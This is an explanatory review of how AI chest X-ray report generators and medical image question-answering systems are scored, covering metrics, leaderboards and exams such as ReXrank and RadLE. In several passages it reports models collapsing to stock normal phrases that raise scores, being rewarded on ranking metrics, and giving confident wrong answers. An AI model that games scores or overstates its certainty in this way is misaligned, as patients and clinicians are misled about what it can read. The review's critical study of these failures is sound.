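Here *g* runs over the different n-grams in the generated report, and *c*(*g*) is the number of times each one occurs in the generated report or the reference. Taking the smaller of the two counts stops a model from gaining by repeating a word that matches. A very short text can still have high precision, so BLEU includes a penalty for brevity:

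$$\text{BLEU-}N = \min\left(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\right) \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{1/N}$$

The reference has *r* words and the generated report has *c*. BLEU-2 uses single words and pairs, and BLEU-4 also uses runs of three and four words.

ROUGE, from 2004, is a family of scores for summaries. ROUGE-L, the one usually used for radiology, is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both the reference report and the generated one, even with other words in between. If that sequence has *L* words, one common version of the score is 2*L*/(*r* + *c*), where *r* and *c* are the numbers of words in the reference and generated reports.

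Suppose a radiologist wrote, "There is no evidence of a pneumothorax on the right." One model copies the sentence but drops the "no", while another rewords the original without changing its meaning.

| Generated sentence | Matching words | Matching pairs | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is evidence of a pneumothorax on the right. | 9 of 9 | 7 of 8 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| The right lung has not collapsed. | 2 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

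Only one word pair in the faulty copy, "is evidence", does not occur in the reference. The copy has nine words against the reference's ten, which gives a brevity penalty of 0.895, so its BLEU-2 is 0.895 × √(1 × 0.875), or 0.84. The correct paraphrase shares only "the" and "right" with the reference. The sentence that falsely reports a collapsed lung therefore scores six times as high as the one that correctly rules it out. In a full report of 100 words, the missing "no" would lower the score even less.

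BERTScore is more flexible because it can partly match different words with related meanings, such as "collapsed" and "pneumothorax". A neural network turns each word into a vector that depends on the words around it, and the score measures how similar the vectors in the two reports are. Because the score is an average over all the words, a single reversed fact may change it very little.

Researchers have known about these weaknesses for years but still report the scores, partly to compare their results with older work. *CliQ-RRG*, from October 2026, uses BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore alongside a measure of clinical content. Even recent systems get low scores, and one 2026 model in the paper's comparison has a BLEU-4 of 0.131 on MIMIC-CXR.

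### Diagnoses, findings and errors

Label-based scores ignore the wording. A program called CheXbert assigns 14 labels to each report, mostly for conditions such as pneumonia and pleural effusion. If the generated report and the reference both describe a condition as present, that is a true positive (TP). A condition only in the generated report is a false positive (FP), and one only in the reference is a false negative (FN). Precision is the positive predictive value, TP/(TP + FP), and recall is the sensitivity, TP/(TP + FN). F1 combines them:

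$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

A model with 60 true positives, 20 false positives and 40 false negatives has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.67. F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a model cannot get a high score by reporting every condition for every patient.

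The faulty copy in the table adds a false positive for pneumothorax, and the paraphrase adds no error if CheXbert interprets it correctly. But the label does not record which lung has collapsed or how badly. Many papers also calculate F1 on just five conditions: atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue), an enlarged heart, consolidation, fluid in the lungs, and pleural effusion. This version of F1 excludes pneumothorax, so it would not register the missed collapsed lung in the invented draft report for the 72-year-old woman. F1 also does not count conditions that a report correctly rules out. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (2023) proposed a separate "negative F1" for this reason.

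RadGraph F1 covers more of the content. A program extracts body parts and observations from both reports, marks each observation as present, absent or uncertain, and records relations such as "located at". F1 measures how much the two sets overlap. In the example, pneumothorax is marked "present" in the faulty copy and "absent" in the reference, so they do not match. The paraphrase also loses points, because RadGraph F1 requires an exact match and "collapsed" and "pneumothorax" are different words. RaTEScore also compares medical terms but accepts synonyms.

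More recent scores use a language model as the judge. In GREEN, the judge lists the findings on which the reports agree and the clinically significant errors in the generated one. With *m* matching findings and *e* significant errors, the score is

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{m}{m + e}$$

and it is 0 if nothing matches. Microsoft's RadFact checks the reports sentence by sentence in both directions. Its precision is the share of generated sentences that the reference supports, and its recall is the share of reference sentences that the generated report supports. FineRadScore asks the judge for the smallest set of line-by-line corrections that would turn the generated report into the reference, grades each correction from 1 to 4 for severity, and keeps the worst grade. The CRIMSON score of Baharoon and colleagues weights errors by their clinical importance and leaves out normal findings. A good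 judge will penalise the faulty copy and accept the paraphrase, but the results depend on which language model does the judging.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReportQA*, start from the fact that doctors use reports to answer questions about patients. A language model converts each reference report into nearly 100 multiple-choice questions, such as where a lesion is or how large. A judge model then answers them from the generated report alone. The resulting score, QAScore, is

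$$\text{QAScore} = \frac{2\,S_{\text{pos}}\,S_{\text{neg}}}{S_{\text{pos}} + S_{\text{neg}}}, \qquad S_{\text{neg}} = e^{-\lambda \,\text{FPR}}$$

where *S*<sub>pos</sub> is the share of correct answers about findings in the reference. FPR is the share of findings absent from the reference that the generated report describes as present, and *λ* determines how heavily these count. If the generated report leaves out a tumour, all the questions about its size and position count as wrong too.

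### Agreement with radiologists' error counts

Shi and colleagues tested nine scores on RadEvalX, a set of 100 generated chest X-ray reports in which two radiologists had counted the errors. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the total number of errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Score | Compares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Runs of up to four words | 0.12 |
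| RadGraph F1 | Findings and relations | 0.17 |
| BLEU-2 | Words and pairs | 0.19 |
| RadCliQ | Combination of four scores | 0.20 |
| BERTScore | Word vectors | 0.26 |
| RaTEScore | Medical terms | 0.35 |
| CheXbert | Condition labels | 0.39 |
| GREEN | Errors found by a language model | 0.42 |
| QAScore | Answers to questions | 0.45 |

GREEN accounts for about 18% of the variation in error counts and RadCliQ for about 4%, based on the square of each score's correlation with those counts. None of the nine scores can show whether an individual report is safe, but averages over thousands of reports can still distinguish a good model from a poor one.

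With 100 reports, the estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around GREEN's 0.42 runs from about 0.24 to 0.57, so the small lead of QAScore, which Shi and colleagues developed, may be due to chance. All the generated reports came from M2Tr, a captioning model from 2020 whose errors may differ from those of current systems.

RadCliQ's poor result matters because many researchers treat RadCliQ as the main score. It combines BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and SembScore, which measures agreement on the 14 labels. Its developers chose the weights to match radiologists' error counts in another dataset, ReXVal, where RadCliQ agreed with the radiologists better than its separate components did. *RadRef* (2026) points out that the 200 reports compared with the references in ReXVal are radiologists' reports on other patients, not model outputs. The dataset's creators selected these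 reports for their high scores on one of four automatic scores. A combination that works on such reports may not work on a model's mistakes.

A review by Liu and colleagues offers similar evidence. Radiologists found an average of 2.58 errors in GPT-5's reports and 3.11 in MedVersa's, but RadCliQ ranked MedVersa clearly ahead on two other test sets.

### ReXrank

The main public ranking of chest X-ray models is *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). It uses four test sets: ReXGradient (10,000 studies from 67 sites), MIMIC-CXR (2,347), IU-Xray (590) and CheXpert Plus (200).

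The ReXGradient test set is private, so developers can't train on its answers. Models that write only the findings are ranked separately from those that also write the impression. On September 9, 2026, the findings-only ranking had 29 models and the other had nine.

ReXrank uses eight scores. Its default is 1/RadCliQ, so higher values are better. In February 2026, UniRG-CXR led on this measure on all four test sets and in both rankings. On ReXGradient and IU-Xray, its score was more than 50% higher than the previous best model's. *CARE-X* still described UniRG-CXR as the state of the art in August.

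That percentage partly reflects reporting the reciprocal of RadCliQ. An improvement in RadCliQ from 1.0 to 0.9 raises the reciprocal by 0.11, while an improvement from 0.5 to 0.4 raises it by 0.50. A 50% higher reciprocal corresponds to a RadCliQ score one third lower. UniRG-CXR's training reward also included three of RadCliQ's four components.

*Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a contest ReXrank held between December 2024 and March 2025. The 24 models are now old, but the results show how much the ranking depends on which score is used. For each score, the table gives the leader on ReXGradient and the rank of GPT-4o, the only general-purpose commercial model. The ranking lists it as "GPT4V", but the organisers ran the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

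| Score | Leading model | Its score | Rank of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | MoERad-IU | 0.227 | 23 |
| BERTScore | MAIRA-2 | 0.436 | 23 |
| SembScore | MedVersa | 0.498 | 23 |
| RadGraph F1 | MoERad-IU | 0.247 | 17 |
| 1/RadCliQ | MoERad-IU | 1.018 | 23 |
| RaTEScore | MoERad-IU | 0.575 | 22 |
| GREEN | CXRMate | 0.550 | 10 |
| 1/FineRadScore | MedVersa and MAIRA-2 | 0.475 | 22 |

GPT-4o ranked second from last on RadCliQ but in the top half on GREEN, slightly ahead of MoERad-IU, which ranked first on RadCliQ. GPT-4o had not learned to write like the radiologists in these datasets, which lowers scores more on metrics that depend on exact words. Style can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o also did badly on SembScore, which compares only the labels.

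MoERad-IU's lead came mostly from normal X-rays. Its 1/RadCliQ was 2.06 on normal X-rays and 0.76 on abnormal ones, where it ranked 13th by FineRadScore. Normal reports resemble one another, so a model that has learned the standard phrases can match them closely. When a test set has many normal cases, learning these phrases raises a model's average score more than finding disease does.

Most of the other models also did worse on abnormal X-rays. By the contest's automatic count, 89% of MedVersa's reports on normal studies had no significant error, compared with 43% on abnormal ones. Under a stricter standard, which excludes reports with any error that calls for action, the share for abnormal studies fell to 12%. Results also varied between hospitals, with MedVersa ranking first at several and between 17th and 20th at three others.

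The scores also disagree about newer models. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* ranks Harrison.ai's model above CheXOne-Reasoning on ReXGradient, using the company's own score for findings and diagnoses. RadGraph F1 reverses the order, with 0.238 for CheXOne-Reasoning and 0.124 for Harrison.Rad. The company says this is because many of the reference reports have extra sections and more detail than the plain findings its model was asked to write. A company's own score is not neutral, but differences in format can change rankings in this way.

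### The choice of reference report

*CTest-Metric* (2026), a study of scores for CT reports, argues that a good score should change in response to small, clinically important factual errors but not in response to writing style. In *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026), Jeong, Li and colleagues tested the effect of style by rewriting the reference reports while keeping the generated reports the same.

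OpenAI's o3 model rewrote radiologists' reports in up to 12 ways. Some versions listed every normal structure and others only the main abnormalities. Others changed the layout, the terminology, the amount of anatomical detail or the way the report expressed uncertainty. A second step checked that the medical meaning had not changed. Thirteen radiologists then reviewed 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports. They judged that the difference could affect a patient's treatment in only 1.2% of pairs, and rated the new version at least as realistic as the original in 92.7%.

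The researchers then scored nine open models on four datasets against both versions. For each kind of rewriting, they measured the spread of the changes in the models' average scores, relative to how much the score normally varies between models and datasets. The averages below give the spread of the middle half of these changes, so a lower number means a more stable score.

| Score | Spread of the changes |
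|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.08 |
| GREEN | 0.25 |
| RaTEScore | 0.38 |
| RadCliQ | 0.51 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.74 |

In one case, the model CheXagent missed a stable granuloma, a small and usually harmless nodule, but correctly reported that the pleura was otherwise normal. GREEN scored the report 0.833, based on five matching findings and one significant error. The rewritten reference summarised the normal findings in a single phrase. GREEN then found no matches and scored the same report 0.

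Such changes do not affect every model equally, and they can reverse a ranking. With the original MIMIC-CXR references, the model Libra was significantly better than CheXOne on RadCliQ. Across 12 kinds of rewritten reference, Libra was significantly better with two, CheXOne was significantly better with six, and there was no clear difference with the other four. Vocabulary explains some of these shifts. MedVersa used the word "cardiomediastinal", which covers the heart and the middle of the chest, in 59.6% of its ReXGradient reports, while MedGemma used it in 0.7%. References that combined the two structures in the same way raised MedVersa's RadCliQ result and lowered MedGemma's.

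Seven of the nine scores had a noticeable number of statistically clear reversals; CRIMSON and CheXbert F1 did not. CRIMSON ignores normal findings, so many changes of style don't affect it, but a model also gets no credit for reporting "no pneumothorax" when the referring doctor asked about it.

Jeong and colleagues recommend comparing models against several versions of each reference and reporting how much the results vary. A hospital choosing a system should use references in its own style, since its doctors may reasonably want reports in that form. Neither step corrects a reference that is incomplete or depends on information the model did not have. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* found that much of what radiologists write in reports cannot be inferred from the image, and calculated BLEU and BERTScore against references with this content removed. If the content is left in, a model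 can gain points by guessing that a finding is "unchanged".

### Normal phrases and missing terms

Scores based on a whole report can also hide a model's tendency to call everything normal. Shi and colleagues compared asking models to write a full report with asking them about each possible finding separately. When the models wrote full reports, they had a strong bias towards negative answers, and described most findings as absent even without an image. When they answered separate questions, they had a milder bias towards positive answers, perhaps because asking about a lesion suggests that there is one.

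The bias comes from the way models learn to write reports, not from QAScore. Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned a small version of Qwen3.5 on brain CT reports. Fine-tuning improved its results on broad categories of disease, but on specific findings it did only about as well as the original model did when answering separate questions. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly taught the model how reports usually look.

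QAScore also ranked the models differently from RadCliQ. Among the general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 on MIMIC-CXR, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.51 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.50. These versions date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them. The best medical model, Hulu-Med, scored 0.47, and MedGemma 1.5 scored 0.34. All the models were better at stating whether a finding was present than at describing it. Most had close to zero accuracy in describing a lesion's margins, whether it was old or new, and how it took up contrast dye.

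Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say* how far a model can simplify its reports without lowering their scores. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on ReXGradient and tested it on 2,000 X-rays, using several ways of choosing the next word. The table compares always choosing the most probable word with two settings that pick words at random according to their probabilities. Temperature controls how often less likely words come up.

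| Choice of words | BERTScore | RaTEScore | Different reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.3% |
| Random, temperature 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 36.3% |
| Random, temperature 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 97.1% |

When the model always chose the most probable word, it produced about six distinct reports for 2,000 patients, while 82% of the radiologists' reports were distinct. Yet this setting scored higher than either setting that sampled words randomly, even on RaTEScore, which compares medical terms. With this setting or beam search, a similar method that follows several likely word sequences at once, the model used only 22 to 38 terms, about 5% of the number in the reference reports.

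Parikh and colleagues also looked for words that radiologists used much more often for one sex, such as "mastectomy" for women and "AICD", an implanted defibrillator, for men. In the repetitive reports, 32 to 35 of these words lost their association with either sex. No clinician checked whether the lost terms would have mattered for the patients, so the count does not show how many omissions, if any, were dangerous.

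More varied reports are not necessarily correct either. At the low temperature, the model associated pneumothorax with men, although the radiologists' reports showed no such pattern. The collapse was unusually severe in this model. LLaVA-Rad, a medical model that the researchers tested on the same data, produced different reports for 46% of patients even when it always chose the most probable word. Still, counting the different reports takes little effort and would immediately reveal a collapse as severe as the first model's.

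### A fall in scores at other hospitals

In November 2026, Fan, Wang and colleagues published results for their model RG-MVR in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*. They trained it on MIMIC-CXR and tested it on data from two other sources without further training.

| Test data | Examinations or records | BLEU-4 | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
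| MIMIC-CXR, Boston | 3,858 | 0.118 | 0.483 |
| IU X-ray, Indiana | 4,168 | 0.110 | 0.202 |
| Xinhua Hospital, Dalian, China | 22 | 0.015 | 0.071 |

Label F1 fell by more than half from Boston to Indiana, while BLEU-4 hardly changed and BLEU-1, which measures single-word overlap, rose from 0.412 to 0.435. A researcher who looked only at word overlap would have concluded that the model worked just as well in Indiana.

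The Chinese test set held only 22 examinations, and the 95% interval for its F1 runs from 0 to 0.15. This interval is too wide to rank models, so the baseline's slightly higher F1 of 0.099 means little. But the whole interval is far below 0.483, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the fall. The causes are harder to separate, because the scanners and reporting style differed and 21 of the 22 patients had an abnormality of the pleura or chest cavity. Two physicians found at least one incorrect or unsupported statement in 20 of the 22 reports.

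Fan and colleagues also gave the model the correct condition labels, taken from the reference reports. Label F1 rose to 0.46, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in recognising the conditions. RadGraph F1 was 0.08, almost the same as without the labels, so the model's descriptions of the conditions still had little in common with those in the radiologists' reports.

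## Question-answering tests on medical images

An automatic score for a whole report depends partly on the wording chosen by the radiologist who wrote the reference report. Questions with fixed answers, such as whether there is fluid around the left lung, avoid most of this problem because the model's answer is either right or wrong. These tests are quick to mark, but the scores depend on where the questions come from and how much the answer options help the model.

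### How the tests are made and marked

Some questions call for a yes or no, some offer a list of answers, and some leave the model to write its own. When there are options, a model can score by luck. Suppose it knows the answer to a share *p* of the questions and guesses the rest at random among *k* options. Its expected accuracy *a*, and the share it really knows, are

$$a = p + \frac{1-p}{k}, \qquad p = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

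If a model picks at random on the questions it can't answer, an accuracy of 70% means that it can answer 40% of the questions in a yes/no test, 60% with four options and 67% with ten. The medical questions in MMMU-Pro, one of the tests that *OctoMed* (2025) uses, have up to ten options.

Free-text questions have no answer options to pick from, but someone has to judge whether each answer is correct. Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018) did this by hand for their test, VQA-RAD, in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*. The answer "right lung" earns a full point if the question is where the lesion is, but half a point if the question is which lobe it is in and the correct answer is the right upper lobe.

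The questions in VQA-RAD come from 15 medical students and clinical fellows, who looked at 315 images of the head, chest and abdomen and wrote down what they would ask a colleague, such as whether the lower parts of the lungs are normal. The set has 3,515 questions, including reworded versions. Of the original questions, 58% are closed, and the answer is nearly always yes or no. These two answers are almost equally common, so a model that always gives the same one does no better than guessing. The best model of 2018 got 61% of the closed questions right.

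*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is much larger. GPT-4o generated its roughly 696,000 questions, each with four options, from radiologists' reports on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. In one question, the correct answer is mild scarring at the base of the left lung, but three models chose fluid or consolidation. GPT-4o received only the reports, so it could not misread the images, but any gaps in the reports carried over into the questions. When radiologists checked 120 early questions, 10.8% had more than one valid answer, mostly questions about which finding was absent. The team then revised its instructions to GPT-4o, and a later study of 300 questions found only two errors.

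*MedXpertQA* (2025) takes its questions from existing exams at or above the level of a medical licence. The part with images, MedXpertQA-MM, has 2,005 five-option questions and 2,839 images from many specialties, including scans, photographs, pathology slides and charts. A question might give a patient's age, symptoms and blood results, show one slice of a CT scan, and ask which treatment should come next, so reading the scan would be only one step towards the answer. Lau and colleagues considered most exam questions unsuitable for training models to describe images, because the answers often require knowledge of treatment or of how common a disease is.

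### Scores with and without answer options

In 2025, the medical model MedGemma-4B scored 83.8% on a random sample of 200 ReXVQA cases, while the best of three radiology residents scored 77.3%. Pal and colleagues call this a milestone at which AI exceeded expert performance, but residents are still training to be radiologists. The percentages correspond to a lead of 13 questions out of 198. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 14 percentage points for the lead. Gaps in the original reports could also have lowered the residents' scores.

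General-purpose models now come close to full marks on written medical exams. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on the Spanish specialty exams of January 2026. The best result was 94.8%. All 12 combinations of model and settings got the same 81% of questions right, so few questions could distinguish the models. The odds of a correct answer on questions with images were about a third of those on other questions, so a model that got 95% of the text questions right would get about 86% of the image questions right. These are general exams, and only some of the images are scans.

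Harrison.ai's tests of its own model allow a comparison between choosing an answer and writing one. The company built a simulation of the FRCR examination, which British radiologists must pass to qualify, because the real papers are not public. In the current format, called Short Cases, each paper has 25 abnormal X-rays. The model describes what it finds, and a language model marks each case out of five. The table gives results from the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* of July 2026. HR1.5+ is a version that can also consult the company's other models.

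| Model | Diagnosis, four options | Normal or abnormal | Short Cases, median out of 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR1.5+ | 78.0% | 78.3% | 86.5 |
| HR1.5 | 82.0% | 82.8% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.6% | 70.6% | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.9% | 66.2% | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 23.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 79.3% | 63.8% | 18.0 |

MedGemma-27B picked the right diagnosis from four options 79% of the time but earned only 14% of the marks when it had to write its own description of the X-ray. GPT-5.4 scored close to Harrison.ai's models when given options but far below them when not. The cases differed between the two formats, so the options may not account for the whole drop. But a list that includes the right diagnosis narrows what the model has to look for, and its wording can give the answer away.

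The pass mark averaged 73 out of 125. HR1.5+ passed 10 of the 16 papers and HR1.5 passed eight, while GPT-5.4, Gemini, Claude and MedGemma passed none. Harrison.ai wrote the papers, chose the marking system and ran the tests, and some of its settings put competitors at a disadvantage. It ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off and limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens, a third of HR1.5's limit. The token limit can't explain all of the gap, since MedGemma was allowed 500 tokens and still came last of the six models. The pass mark is also debatable, because the company's own radiologists arrived at a much lower one when they checked it.

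### Radiology's Last Exam

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) at Ashoka University in India, who had no model of their own in the comparison, set a harder test without answer options in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. They collected 50 difficult X-ray, CT and MRI cases from radiologists at several institutions and asked for the single most specific diagnosis in each. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct answer earned half a point. The markers did not know who had given each answer. The researchers tested four qualified radiologists, four trainees and five models, using the models through their ordinary web interfaces in August 2025.

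| Reader | Date of test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 2025 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, through the developer interface | November 2025 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, on the web | November 2025 | 51% |
| Trainees | 2025 | 45% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | August 2025 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | August 2025 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1% |

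The November results are from the same team's follow-up, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). Google's newer model scored over 20 points more than its predecessor had three months earlier. The cases are private, so Google is unlikely to have trained on them. With only 50 cases, the scores are imprecise, and the 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from 20% to 42%. Gemini's three runs through the developer interface scored 26, 29.5 and 30 out of 50.

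By July 2026 the team had released RadLE 2.0, with 200 cases and 16 models. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* gives the results. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and almost matched the radiologists, but the main score also takes account of confidence. Readers rate how sure they are from 0 to 4, and may answer "I don't know". A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" earns nothing. The radiologists scored 989 of 2,000 possible points, and the top model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

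The maximum is ten points a case. A model that answered every case with full confidence and got half of them right would gain 1,000 points, lose 1,000, and finish with zero. If it had declined the 100 cases it got wrong, it would have scored 1,000 and beaten the radiologists. According to the research team, several models lost points this way, especially the open-weight models and those built for medicine, which attempted nearly every case. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at recognising which cases to hand over to a radiologist.

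These scores are among the newest that compare models with radiologists, but companies have replaced some of the models since July. The gap in accuracy closed so quickly between the two versions of the test that a result from 2025 is a poor guide to current systems. Because the two versions used different cases, the difference between their scores does not measure the progress exactly.

### Whether medical training helps

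Harrison.ai's results suggest that training on radiology makes a large difference, but RadLE 2.0 suggests the opposite. Neither compares a model before and after medical training. McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues came closer in April 2026 with *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, which compared Gemma 3 with MedGemma and LLaVA with LLaVA-Med, all small open models.

The researchers chose four tasks and ranked them from easy to hard by the number of visual signs a doctor has to weigh. The models had to detect a tumour on a brain MRI, pneumonia on a chest X-ray, melanoma in a close-up of a skin spot, and invasive cancer in a tissue sample. Each task had 50 images with the disease and 50 without, and the researchers asked about each image in 12 ways.

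On brain tumours, medical training appeared to improve results for one pair of models and worsen them for the other. MedGemma reached an F1 of 83 out of 100, compared with 70 for Gemma, but LLaVA-Med reached 25, compared with 66 for LLaVA. MedGemma had the highest F1 on pneumonia, at 59. Most of the models scored near or below chance on melanoma and tissue samples. On the tissue samples, MedGemma's F1 of 38 was lower than Gemma's, even though MedGemma had trained on images of this kind.

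F1 can make a model look better than it is in a test like this. A model that answers "pneumonia" to all 100 X-rays finds all 50 patients and wrongly flags the other 50, which gives an F1 of 67. LLaVA-Med's results on the pneumonia task fit that pattern. Its F1 was either 67 or 0, depending on the question, and exactly half of its answers were right each time.

The researchers also counted refusals as wrong answers, which affects the comparison. When they asked directly for a one-word answer on whether an X-ray showed pneumonia, Gemma gave no usable answer for 84 of the 100 images, while MedGemma failed to give one only once. Some of MedGemma's advantage on that task may therefore come from answering more often rather than from interpreting the images more accurately.

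McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that medical fine-tuning brings no consistent benefit. Their evidence supports this for small models, although they used only 100 images per task. The conclusion does not extend to a system like Harrison.Rad 1.5, which was trained on millions of imaging studies in a narrow field. The amount of training and how closely it fits the task probably matter more than whether a developer calls the model medical. General-purpose models can also perform well without medical fine-tuning, as GPT-5.4 did in the tests by Shi and colleagues.

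### Where the errors arise

A wrong answer may mean that the model missed the abnormality, or that it detected it but drew the wrong conclusion. *ABRA* (2026) separates these possibilities using multi-step tasks in which the model works as an agent that operates a medical scan viewer by itself. It has to open images, look up the information stored with them, and submit a result. In one condition the model receives the correct reading and only has to carry out the steps, while in the other it has to read the scans itself.

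| Model | Marking lesions, reading supplied | Marking lesions, own reading | BI-RADS, reading supplied | BI-RADS, own reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The scores run from 0 to 1. BI-RADS is the scale radiologists use to rate how suspicious a breast scan looks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the steps perfectly when it was given the right reading, but almost never marked the lesions correctly without it. So most of the models could operate the viewer but had trouble reading the images. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, because it lost many points even when given the reading. Models also sometimes left out findings when a patient had several lesions and scans from different dates. Smaller models occasionally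 changed a correct reading that they only had to pass on.

Tests of a single image give similar results. DQBM's *Vision-Language Models Miss Lung Nodules* (August 2026) reports a trial of six models on 247 chest X-rays. CT scans showed which patients had nodules, so the answer key did not depend on what a radiologist had noticed on the X-ray. The most sensitive model found 27.3% of the nodules. The researchers had not adapted the models or their instructions to the task, and radiologists can also find nodules hard to see on a plain X-ray.

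Extra reasoning should not help much if a model's errors come from misreading the image. On the first RadLE test, Datta and colleagues ran GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found only minimal differences in accuracy. Its written reasoning on one case of appendicitis shows how an early mistake can carry through to the diagnosis. GPT-5 did not reliably find the appendix, and went back and forth between two kinds of bowel obstruction and Crohn's disease before settling on a wrong diagnosis. Gemini 3.0 Pro located the appendix, described its swollen wall and the inflamed fat around it, and got the diagnosis right. The two accounts differ from the first step, finding the appendix, although written reasoning is not a dependable record of how a model arrived at its answer.

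McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether models could describe signs of disease that their short answers left out. They had each model describe the image freely, then gave only the description to GPT-5.1 and asked it for the diagnosis. This raised F1 by 10 to 23 points on the tasks of medium difficulty, so the descriptions included some signs of disease that the models had failed to use in their own answers. Performance on the hardest tasks stayed poor because the descriptions gave GPT-5.1 too little information. The numbers inside the vision encoders separated healthy from diseased images well on some datasets and poorly on others, which suggests that both seeing and reasoning contribute to the errors.

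### What exams leave out

Exams on medical images leave out part of a radiologist's work. RadLE's first version consisted of single images, even for the CT cases, which made up nearly half of the test. Whoever submitted the case had already chosen an image that showed the disease. The organisers also excluded cases with many plausible diagnoses and those that needed another type of scan to settle, although radiologists have to report on such patients too.

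The share of normal images in a test can change which model scores higher. HR1.5+ did better than HR1.5 on the Short Cases format, in which every X-ray is abnormal. In the exam's older format, which the Royal College of Radiologists retired in 2025, about half of the 30 X-rays in a paper were normal. HR1.5 passed 24% of 70 simulated papers in that format, while HR1.5+ passed 16%. Harrison.ai says this is because HR1.5+ tends to give detailed descriptions even when there is nothing to describe. A hospital where most X-rays are normal would have chosen the wrong version if it had relied on the Short Cases results.

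Earlier scans are usually missing as well. VQA-RAD has one image per patient, and Pal and colleagues removed questions that involved a comparison. That made the test fairer, since the model had no earlier scan to compare with, but it excluded questions about whether a shadow is new, which radiologists answer every day.

Most tests also stop after one question, whereas a doctor can add the patient's history or ask the model to look again. In an example from Harrison.ai, a patient's cancer had spread to both lungs. With the X-ray alone, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 all suggested an infection. Once they had the clinical history, Gemini and Claude reported metastases, while GPT-5.4 still described pneumonia. The company picked this example itself, and it is impossible to tell whether Gemini and Claude recognised the nodules or inferred the cancer from the history.

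A longer conversation can also make a model do worse. On Harrison.ai's internal multi-turn test, RadCoverage-VQA, MedGemma-27B scored 15% and HR1.5 scored 67%. Harrison.ai thinks MedGemma scored low partly because the test's format differs from the conversations it was trained on.

### Doctors and patients questioning chatbots

Doctors already ask ordinary chatbots such questions. Before building RadLE, Datta and colleagues surveyed ten radiologists and trainees and found that many used consumer AI apps to discuss difficult cases and get a first interpretation of the images. Trainees often did this on their phones when they might once have asked a colleague. The survey was too small to estimate how common this is among radiologists in general.

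AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a study of radiologists working with a language model on chest imaging. The collaboration was more likely to succeed when the model was confident (odds ratio 3.82) and when the reader was more expert (2.06). When the model gave better explanations, readers rejected fewer of its correct suggestions but accepted more of its wrong ones. More expert readers were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion.

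That is a concern for patients, who lack such expertise and may ask a chatbot about a scan before a doctor has explained it. Datta and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of patients who trusted a chatbot's interpretation over their doctor's. The Decoder reports that a growing number of people upload X-rays and MRI scans, but gives no figures. Exam scores can't make up for this missing data, because they don't cover what patients ask, which images they upload, or whether they see a doctor afterwards.

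## Experiments that take the image away

Developers often cite high scores on question-answering tests as evidence that their models can read medical images. A simple check is to compare these scores with the text-only baseline, the accuracy without the images. If the two are close, a high score is not evidence that the model can read the images, because it could have answered nearly as many questions correctly from the text alone.

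A model may answer correctly without the image because the question mentions symptoms that point to one diagnosis, because the wrong options are implausible, or because the question was in its training data. A high score without the image does not show which of these happened. It also does not show what the model does when it has the image, since a doctor who could guess the diagnosis from the patient's history would still look at the scan.

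### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

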